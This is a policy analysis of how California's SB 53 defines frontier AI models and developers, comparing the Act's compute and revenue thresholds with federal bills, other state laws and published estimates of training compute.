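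The timing consideration's phrase "before beginning to train or deploy" could allow a test that takes place after training but before release. But the provision also favors earlier determinations "if possible", and using compute makes them possible. A capability test would therefore need some other advantage large enough to justify the delay.

The targets can also make early determination harder. If the frontier means within a year of the best model, a company starting a six-month training run must guess what its rivals will release in the meantime. With a fixed compute threshold, the company doesn't have to guess, but the threshold becomes less accurate as the frontier moves. A threshold based on users would delay the determination further, because nobody can count a model's users until after release. The developer of an open-weight model may never know how many people run it on their own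 machines.

Arnold and Bernardo thought the draft report's three criteria were incomplete. They asked the working group to add how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly a company can predict its status, and how well the measure stays accurate over time. They thought compute did well on clarity and resistance to evasion and correlated strongly with advanced capabilities, though capabilities themselves tracked risk better. The final report kept the three criteria, and the Legislature did not include tracking risk or resisting evasion among the five considerations.

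The omission of risk is less serious than it looks, because the targets and the Act's purposes still guide the review. For example, a threshold of 10,000 employees would be easy to apply in advance and fairly easy for outsiders to check, but it would be useless for finding frontier AI developers. The bigger gap is that no consideration specifically requires the Department to ask how easily a company could avoid a proposed definition. Two companies might divide a model's training so that neither crosses the compute threshold, or a company might distill a model it cannot lawfully release without a report. The Department can still examine these tactics as "recent developments".

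In the statutory text as Public.Law reproduces it, the Department should aim for earlier and simpler determinations "if possible", but the aim of external verifiability has no such qualification. That might support choosing a definition outsiders can check over one that is slightly simpler. But the wording is weak evidence for a ranking, and the Department would do better to explain why verification matters more in the particular case. It might also avoid some of the conflict by using compute as a first filter and examining capabilities afterward, an approach that Bommasani and colleagues favored if lawmakers used compute at all.

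### What the public told the Department

The Department must also consider input from stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The word "including" allows for others, such as safety advocates and members of the public. The Department collected stakeholders' input through the web form described earlier, which had a deadline of June 1, 2026.

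The Department, which might publish the responses, told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information. Publication would help outsiders judge whether the final recommendations reflected the evidence. But the restriction may have kept out some of the most useful evidence. For example, a developer might know from the compute and test results of its unreleased models that 10^26 was a poor threshold, but it would have had to make those figures public or argue in general terms.

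No submission from a company, academic, open-source group or advocacy organization appears to have become public by early December 2026, so it is impossible to say what respondents asked for or whether most wanted to keep the current thresholds.

Earlier consultations give some idea of what the Department might have heard. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 submissions on their March 2025 draft, with academia, industry and civil society each providing at least a quarter. Many respondents wanted thresholds that could change over time. Some considered compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who addressed the subject accepted that these thresholds had significant flaws.

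In the same consultation, the AI Alliance, an open-source group, argued in its *Feedback on the Draft Report* that AI rules were already complex and fragmented, and that adding to the confusion would be counterproductive. It wanted the report to present open-source development as a way of addressing wider concerns about AI, and noted that the European Union's AI Act has exemptions for open-source models. These arguments might lead to a request for an open-source exemption in California, but the group was not commenting on the Department's review.

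The business groups' 2025 letter, as quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, was more specific about one definitional problem. The groups wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. They could have repeated this request to the Department, since the enacted definitions still leave some doubt about who is responsible for such models. In August 2026, too late for the form, OpenAI asked California to cover models still in training.

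## Is there another definition for California to align with?

As of early December 2026, the Department did not have to follow any federal definition. The duty to align begins only when a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, and none in force appears to define frontier models or their developers for managing catastrophic risk. Several other measures come close but do not trigger the duty. Two presidents issued executive orders on advanced AI, members of Congress wrote bills with definitions much like California's, and New York and Illinois enacted laws that share California's wording.

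### Executive orders and agency guidance

California's threshold of 10^26 operations came from the federal government. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace these figures with fuller technical conditions and keep those up to date. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, eight months before Newsom signed SB 53.

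If the order had survived, it would have been hard to say whether its threshold counted as federal law. The order relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, and required companies to report, so a lawyer could have argued that it did. But an executive order is mainly an instruction from the President to federal agencies, and the next President can cancel it quickly, as Trump did. A regulation is harder to undo, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments before changing it. The Legislature seems unlikely to have wanted California's definitions to follow anything as easily reversed as an executive order.

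The closest thing to a qualifying regulation was a January 2025 Commerce Department rule that restricted exports of the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Even if some of the text still counted as "adopted", its purpose was to control who abroad could obtain the weights, which is not the purpose of SB 53. Aligning with the rule would also change almost nothing, because SB 53 already uses 10^26 operations as its threshold.

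The June 2026 executive order is an easier case than Biden's. According to CSIS, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and the White House then briefly considered a government review of the most capable models before release. The order set up only a voluntary framework, under which participating companies give the government early access to their models. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that the White House had outlined the framework to a handful of technology companies but had not published the specifics. Advocacy groups wrote to complain, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the document.

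Even if the framework contains a precise threshold, that threshold would not trigger the duty to align, because companies join the framework by choice. The administration could presumably revise the framework without asking Congress. It would also be odd for California to align with a definition the public can't read.

On June 12, the federal government issued a binding export-control directive that blocked non-U.S. citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive restricted those two models without defining a class of models, so it gave the Department no general definition to copy.

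The Department must consider agency guidance but does not have to align with it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests advanced models, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The Department would have to align with that definition only if a federal law or regulation adopted it.

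### The bills before Congress

The definitions in pending bills have not been adopted, but they are worth reading closely because the Department may one day have to align with them, and the bills differ over who could update them.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that would cover any "advanced artificial intelligence system" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. California's process is fairly similar, since an agency recommends changes to the definition and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

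The bipartisan House draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is dated June 2 and labeled a "discussion draft", which means that its sponsors circulated it for comment rather than asking the House to pass it. Its definition of a frontier model matched California's, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft also set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue.

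The draft was less like California's law in its treatment of smaller companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft added a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers as well as large ones. A laboratory with $20 million in revenue would have the lighter duties under SB 53 but might not have counted as a frontier developer under the draft.

Obernolte and Trahan then reworked part of the draft into a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later training much as California does. But it measures a company's size differently. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in gross revenue over the previous 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. A "very large"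 developer needs more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

This would partly solve the problem of the well-funded laboratory that sells very little. Suppose the laboratory has earned $20 million in each of the last three years and spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI. Its three-year revenue is $60 million, so the federal bill would treat it as large, while California would not. A software company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $300 million on AI over three years, including one model just above the compute threshold, would be large under California's definition but not under the bill's.

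The bill also recalculates a company's status on the first day of every month. A company whose spending passed $1 billion in March could become large in April, whereas under SB 53 a year's revenue doesn't count until the following January.

The bill's definition of "affiliate" would be risky to copy. California includes any company that controls the developer "directly" or through intermediaries, but the bill mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it would exclude a parent company that owned a laboratory outright, and the parent's revenue would not count. This looks like a drafting mistake. If Congress enacted it, the Department could argue that following it would defeat the Act's purposes, and align with the rest of the bill's wording.

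The bill also drops California's requirement that the developer itself "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. That requirement is the best argument for leaving out companies like Airbnb that only fine-tune other people's models. The bill refers to an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, which could mean the company's own compute or the model's total. It is already uncertain whether California's definition covers these companies, and adopting the bill's wording would make it more uncertain.

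### A federal threshold that can only rise

The U.S. House of Representatives text would let a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, change the thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would review the figures for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years and publish the conclusion and the reasons for it. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication.

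However, the Under Secretary could only increase the thresholds. This fits badly with the bill's standard, which is to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The Under Secretary would have to take account of improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. If research showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help a novice build a biological weapon, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover them, and Congress would have to pass another law.

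California could inherit the same problem. Suppose Congress passed the bill and the Under Secretary later raised the compute threshold to 10^27. The new threshold would be in a federal regulation, so the duty to align would apply. The Department could probably show a conflict with the Act's purposes if the models between 10^26 and 10^27 still included some of the best in the world. If those models had fallen well behind, the federal change would do what the Department's own review is supposed to do.

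The bill also counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident even when nobody is hurt. Aligning with the bill would not add this rule to SB 53, because the Department does not review the definition of "critical safety incident".

None of this was close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill waiting in two House committees after its introduction on July 23. On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to her announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. The same day, three other House members published an outline of a competing plan, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outline or summary is even further from adoption than a bill, and alignment depends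 on the exact wording.

Given the calendar, Congress is very unlikely to enact a definition before the first report. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the report is due. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

A federal law might also make alignment less important. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Such a law would give the Department a definition to align with but suspend much of SB 53, which uses that definition. The sponsors narrowed this preemption after seven weeks of comments on the draft, according to a release from Trahan's office reproduced by Capitol Releases. The importance of alignment would depend on how much of SB 53 the final wording left in force.

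### New York and Illinois

Other states' laws cannot trigger the duty either, because it covers only federal definitions. But they affect what a change in California would achieve, and New York's first attempt shows some alternatives.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally based its definitions on spending as well as compute. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes the version that the New York legislature passed in June 2025. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The act also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. A large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Revenue didn't matter, so the act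 would have covered the laboratory with $3 billion from investors and almost no sales.

The cost floor would have adjusted automatically as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the two tests for a frontier model coincide. If the price then halves, a model needs more than 2 × 10^26 operations to meet the cost test, and smaller models are no longer covered, without a report or a new bill. But the adjustment works only in one direction, like the power in the federal bill, and it makes coverage depend on what each company pays. A company with a large discount on its chips might not be covered even if its model is identical to a competitor's covered model.

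The distillation clause also covered less than its wording suggests. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, its $5 million threshold corresponds to 5 × 10^24 operations. The 40-billion-parameter student model described earlier took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, including those the teacher used to generate its training text. It would have cost about $2.2 million, so the clause would not have covered it. At three times the price per operation, the model would have cost about $6.7 million, and the clause would have applied.

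New York dropped both provisions before anyone could see how they worked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 replaced the cost floor and the distillation clause with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The amendments aligned New York with California but ended its explicit coverage of distilled models.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which also defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the think tank AEI, lists all three state laws as enacted. The definition has heavier consequences in Illinois. CSIS found that SB 315 requires developers to use third-party evaluators, while California only requires them to disclose whether they did. A company whose model is just above the threshold may therefore care more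 about it in Illinois than in California.

It is less clear how New York or Illinois would revise these definitions. The Center for Data Innovation compared the three state laws and the European one, but mentioned a way to update the definition only for California, which reviews it annually, and the European Union, where the Commission can change the threshold itself. This is weak evidence that the other two states have no such duty or power, since a short commentary could easily have left one out. Sexton (2026) wrote in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the European Union expressly lets officials designate a model based on its capabilities even if it falls below the threshold, while New York and California do not. Unless an agency in New York or Illinois can change its state's definition, that state's legislature would have to pass a bill to follow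 California.

The agreement among the states may still influence the Department, which must aim for definitions that reflect widely accepted national standards. A definition that three states use and federal drafts repeat could reasonably count as such a standard. But the agreement isn't independent evidence that 10^26 is the right number, because California took it from a federal order, New York amended its law to match California's, and Illinois used the same test.

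### International standards

No international standard appears to set a threshold for deciding which models need rules on catastrophic risk. The best-known AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems, apply to organizations of any size and contain no compute threshold.

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies signed in May 2024, use the word "thresholds" in a different sense, to mean the points at which a model's risks would become intolerable. The companies promised to set these thresholds and decide what they would do if a model reached them. A company might resolve not to release a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent. That is a rule for handling a model, and an outsider can't use it to determine which companies a law should cover.

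The most prominent threshold abroad is the European Union's 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. It is set by a law rather than an international standard, but the Department could reasonably consider it.

### If California changes its definitions alone

New York and Illinois copied California's wording, so any change California makes alone will make its law differ from theirs. The effects depend on the direction of the change.

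If California raised its threshold to 10^27 and New York and Illinois kept theirs, a company with a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations and available nationwide would no longer have duties for that model in California. It would have less paperwork but would still need a compliance program for the other two states. California's Office of Emergency Services would stop receiving its incident reports, and the company's staff in California could lose the Act's whistleblower protections. The public would lose less, because the other states' laws would still require the company to publish safety information.

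Lowering the threshold would have a larger effect. If California chose 3 × 10^25, a developer with a model at 5 × 10^25 would have to comply there even though New York and Illinois did not cover it. The developer would publish its transparency report on a public website, so people in other states would benefit from a rule their own legislatures had not adopted. The developer would probably see this as California regulating the whole country.

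Companies and many policy analysts would prefer to avoid either kind of split. The Center for Data Innovation warns that diverging definitions would make AI governance more complicated, and Sexton calls harmonizing the states' requirements an immediate priority until Congress acts. This is a reason to leave the definitions unchanged in the first report, especially if the evidence for a change is thin. It is a weaker reason if the evidence is strong, because states that wait for each other to act would all keep a flawed definition.

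California also has more influence than most states. Ziosi and colleagues expect how it carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad, and New York's amendments are a good example. Michigan and Massachusetts were considering similar bills when CSIS compared them in 2026, and legislators there could adopt revised California wording without amending an existing law. But New York changed its definitions only three months after the governor signed the RAISE Act, and a state may be harder to persuade once companies have built their compliance programs around its law.

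Clarifying the existing text would be less disruptive than moving a threshold. All three laws are probably unclear about whose compute counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. If California amended its Act to settle this, companies would have a clear answer there and a persuasive argument in New York and Illinois. However, the amendment would not bind judges in those two states, who could read the old wording the other way.

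## Do the current thresholds still identify the frontier?

By late 2026 the compute threshold no longer matched the frontier well. Some of the strongest open-weight models appear to have used about a twentieth of the threshold's 10^26 operations, so the Act does not cover them. The threshold still covered few models that had fallen behind the frontier, but that number seemed likely to grow quickly. Arnold and Bernardo had warned in 2025 that a threshold could miss frontier models and cover outdated ones at the same time, a result they called "truly unfortunate, but entirely plausible". The revenue threshold has caused less trouble so far, mainly because few companies with low revenue can afford to train a model above the compute threshold.

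### How many models have crossed 10^26

Most public estimates of training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. An Epoch list that runs to about mid-2025 includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. A later Epoch dataset adds Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26, but has no figure for Claude Opus 4. Epoch has high confidence only in the Grok-3 estimate and labels those for Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 "speculative".

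The true number is almost certainly higher, because many leading models have no compute estimate. The later dataset has none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch AI can calculate the compute. Otherwise, it may estimate compute from the hardware, the cost, or the model's scores on standard tests. Epoch checked the test-score method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that large, a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^26 could be above or below the threshold.

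The best-known forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch projected each year's largest training run from chip spending, chip performance per dollar and training time. It then assumed that the compute used for other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, and counted the models above the threshold.

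The forecast is very uncertain. If spending on the biggest computing clusters levels off and only one or two companies keep up, Epoch AI expects about 10 models by 2027 and 60 by 2030. If investment booms and many companies share in it, Epoch AI expects about 80 and 500. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred, but it relies on the same forecast, so its warning is not independent support.

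The forecast's accuracy so far is also hard to judge. Three models are known, well short of the 10 predicted for the start of 2026, but models with no published figures could easily make up the difference.

The forecast doesn't directly measure companies' compliance work either. Epoch counts a base model and its later versions as one model, while the Act requires a separate transparency report for a substantially modified version. But a large developer with ten frontier models needs only one frontier AI framework.

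### Covered models that have fallen behind

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so the threshold of 10^26 operations is quickly falling behind the largest training runs.

In its forecast, Epoch AI counts a model as near the frontier of compute if its training used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest run. On the published figures, 10^26 operations still met that test. Epoch's September 2026 summary listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, and 10^26 is a fifth of its estimated compute. But 10^26 would no longer qualify if the largest run doubled in size, which would take about five months at the recent rate of growth.

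The threshold of 10^26 operations may already be far below the largest training run. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which would make the threshold about 8% of the largest run. The guess is plausible given the hardware now available. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At 40% of their peak speed, that many H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two days and 5 × 10^27 in 100 days. But a company may use much of its data center to serve customers, so this capacity doesn't show that anyone has trained such a model.

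By 2030 the mismatch would be much larger. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, 10^26 operations would be about average for a notable model by then. Only 11 models released that year would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, but the threshold would cover more than 200 models in total.

Covering an old model usually adds little work for its developer, because the developer has already published the transparency report. The burden falls mainly on companies that reach the threshold late. For example, if a carmaker first trained a general-purpose model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2029, and the leading developers were by then using a hundred times as much, the carmaker would have to write a framework and report its assessments of catastrophic risk even though its model was far behind the frontier.

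### Frontier models below the threshold

The best evidence that the threshold misses frontier models comes from open-weight models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable of these had lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The auditing proposal and the Frontier Model Forum both set a one-year limit in their definitions of the frontier, and a four-month lag is well within it.

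Epoch's dataset shows how little training compute some of these models needed:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

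Grok 4 is the only model in the table above the compute threshold, but it doesn't have the highest score. Kimi K2.5, released less than seven months later by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. The two models' error ranges almost completely overlap.

Grok 4 is probably an extreme case. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that xAI's recent models may have been inefficient for their size. But even if Grok 4 had needed only a fifth of its estimated compute, that would still be about 17 times as much as Kimi K2.5 used.

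Moonshot's next generation was larger but probably still below the threshold. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's new model rivaled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 104 billion active parameters for the model. By the usual formula, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 160 trillion training tokens. With 30 trillion, the model would use 1.9 × 10^25, or 19% of the threshold. Reinforcement learning could push the total over the threshold, but only if it used several times as much compute as the original training.

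Benchmarks may make these models look closer to the leaders than they are in the areas the Act addresses. Axios also reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei runs a competitor and may not be a neutral judge, but his estimate would also put the Chinese models within a year of the best.

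### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A leading American company's best model may also have fallen below the compute threshold when it was released. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was the first model in its series that probably took less training compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that if compute had kept growing as it did in earlier generations, GPT-5's pretraining (the initial training on broad data) would have taken about 10^27 operations.

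OpenAI instead put more effort into post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new methods of teaching models to reason, developed around September 2024, let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In its example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training gets equally good results after cutting pretraining to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged.

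Epoch's published estimates put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25. Both figures are rough, and they don't clearly confirm that GPT-5 used less. But the newsletter's cost figures suggest that GPT-4.5 used more than Epoch's estimate. The newsletter puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At the same price per operation, $200 million of pretraining would buy about 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to put GPT-4.5 above the threshold and make the comparison correct.

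More important for California, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 without a big increase in training compute, and the best available estimate puts GPT-5 a third below the threshold. If the estimate is right, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025 would not have counted as a frontier model under the Act, which took effect the following January.

This may have been temporary for the leading companies. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, a developer can't expand post-training much without a large increase in total training compute. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but no estimate of their training compute appears to be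 public.

### How fast the compute for a fixed capability falls

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute each year. If the compute required falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the Act would take about 2.5 × 10^25 by January 1, 2027, when the Department's first report is due.

The result depends heavily on the rate:

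| Yearly fall in compute | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold (half every 16 months) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 2.23-fold | 4.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The slowest rate comes from Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary that gives no source for it. The rate matches a figure OpenAI published in 2020 for image-recognition systems, so it may not apply to today's language models. The other three rates appear in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a research review. Its author, who had helped produce the threefold estimate, now thinks tenfold is more likely, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate,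 which would reduce the compute to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year.

The estimates differ so much because researchers have little good data. Some pick a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and measure how quickly that amount of compute falls. Epoch AI shows how this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well, and seems to have used a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the improvement over 12 months would be more than 200 million times. Others fit a statistical model to many AI models at once, but this can mean assuming that every company's methods are equally good at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting this assumption could make the estimated rate of improvement as much as nine times slower.

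The 2.23-fold figure comes from controlled experiments, which avoid some of these problems. However, the researchers trained only small models, with at most 10^18 operations, and extrapolated the results to 10^23. They also found that some improvements reduce compute by a larger factor at larger scales. Replacing an older design with the one that modern language models use cut the compute needed by a factor of about six at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. The table applies the same reduction at every scale, so it is only a rough guide.

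Filling these gaps with figures on the price of using AI, which has fallen much faster, would be a mistake. Epoch AI reports that the price of getting a given level of performance from a language model has dropped between ninefold and 900-fold a year. A company can lower that price by using cheaper chips, accepting a smaller profit or running a smaller model, none of which necessarily reduces the compute needed for training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to isolate technical progress by looking at open-weight models, where competition keeps profits down, and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. But its results still reflect the number of operations needed to answer a question, not to train the model.

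Frontier models can remain covered by the Act even as the compute needed for a given capability falls, because leading developers can use the compute they save to train better models. A model that matches the best of 2025 won't be at the frontier in 2027, but any dangerous capabilities it has will still be dangerous, and at the threefold annual rate a developer could by then reproduce them with a ninth of the compute.

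Correcting the two errors would therefore require opposite changes. The threshold would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering the same capability for two years at the threefold rate, but rise to 2.5 × 10^27 to keep up with the largest training runs.

### Computing that the threshold leaves out

Training compute is also a weaker indicator of what a model can do when the model does a lot of computing after training. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and its user can often pay for it to work longer. The Act doesn't count the operations used in answering. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations might break into a network if it makes a thousand attempts, while a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 might fail on its only attempt, but only the second would be a frontier model under the Act.

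The Center for Data Innovation considers training compute a poor measure of reasoning models for this reason. Arnold and Bernardo were less worried, arguing that when two models use the same amount of computing to answer a query, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Both points can be right, because users don't all use the same amount of computing.

On an ordinary reading of the Act, a model's compute total also excludes work outside the final training run, such as earlier research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, and 23% and 12% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models the companies never released. This work helps a company find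 a cheaper way to train its final model. The estimates measure money rather than operations, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

### How much compute distillation saves

On the better reading of the Act, a distilled model's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a language model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Cuts that large are less likely for a modern general-purpose model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that a developer can probably cut compute severalfold while keeping a broad range of abilities, but that a tenfold cut is unlikely. With a sixfold cut, a developer could reproduce the capabilities of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations using only 8.3 × 10^25, just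 below the threshold.

The losses also vary by subject. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 37 billion active parameters, with several smaller models trained on its answers. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on a difficult science test. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. A distilled model can therefore score close to the frontier on one test and well below it on another.

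Distillation doesn't take an enormous amount of text. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of training on Claude's answers. If the accusation is true, distillation could explain part of how Chinese companies got so close to the frontier with so little compute, but probably not all of it. They would still need their own reinforcement learning to make a model reason well across many kinds of task, and they can't copy a model that its developer keeps private.

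### The revenue threshold

The leading companies have revenues far above the $500 million threshold. Google's parent, Alphabet, had about $350 billion in revenue in 2024, or 700 times the threshold, and all of it counts because Alphabet is an affiliate. Grok's developer is now part of SpaceX, so it qualifies as a large developer regardless of its AI revenue.

Anthropic doesn't have a rich parent company, but its spending gives some idea of its size. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors can cover spending that exceeds revenue for a while, so the estimate doesn't establish Anthropic's revenue. Still, the estimated quarterly spending was almost 20 times the annual revenue threshold for a large frontier developer.

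Some capable developers are much smaller. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million on compute for research and development over the 12-month periods studied. Their revenue may well be below $500 million, although the spending figures can't prove it. But the compute threshold leaves them out regardless of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10^24 operations to train, so that model would not make the company a frontier developer.

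The revenue test rarely changes a developer's duties because large training runs are so expensive. Denain and Wu assume that a chip costs between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour and runs at 15% to 35% of its peak speed during pretraining. At the middle of both ranges, 10^26 operations cost about $250 million, and the extremes give a range of roughly $120 million to $560 million. If the final run takes between 10% and 23% of the research compute budget, as it did at the three companies, a developer that does one such run spends between $1.1 billion and $2.6 billion on research compute. A company with less than $500 million in revenue would need a lot of money from investors to afford this. Such a company would have the lighter duties, but none is publicly known to have trained a model above 10^26 operations.

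The test is likely to matter more later. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the $250 million run would cost about $170 million after one year and $110 million after two, so smaller companies could start to cross the compute threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Researchers were debating compute thresholds well before the Act passed. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute tracks capability and risk reasonably well, that developers can measure it before training, and that outsiders can potentially check it. However, they wanted regulators to use it only as a first filter and to base precautions on other evidence, such as tests of a model's capabilities.

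Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models were already outperforming much larger ones, and better data and techniques applied after pretraining could improve a model with little extra compute.

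Hooker's objections look stronger now than they did in 2024. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are good examples of what she described, and Kimi K2.5 matched a model that probably used dozens of times as much compute. Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores also shows the relationship between the two weakening. The method worked fairly well for older language models, but Epoch declined to use it for reasoning models because they might not follow the same pattern.

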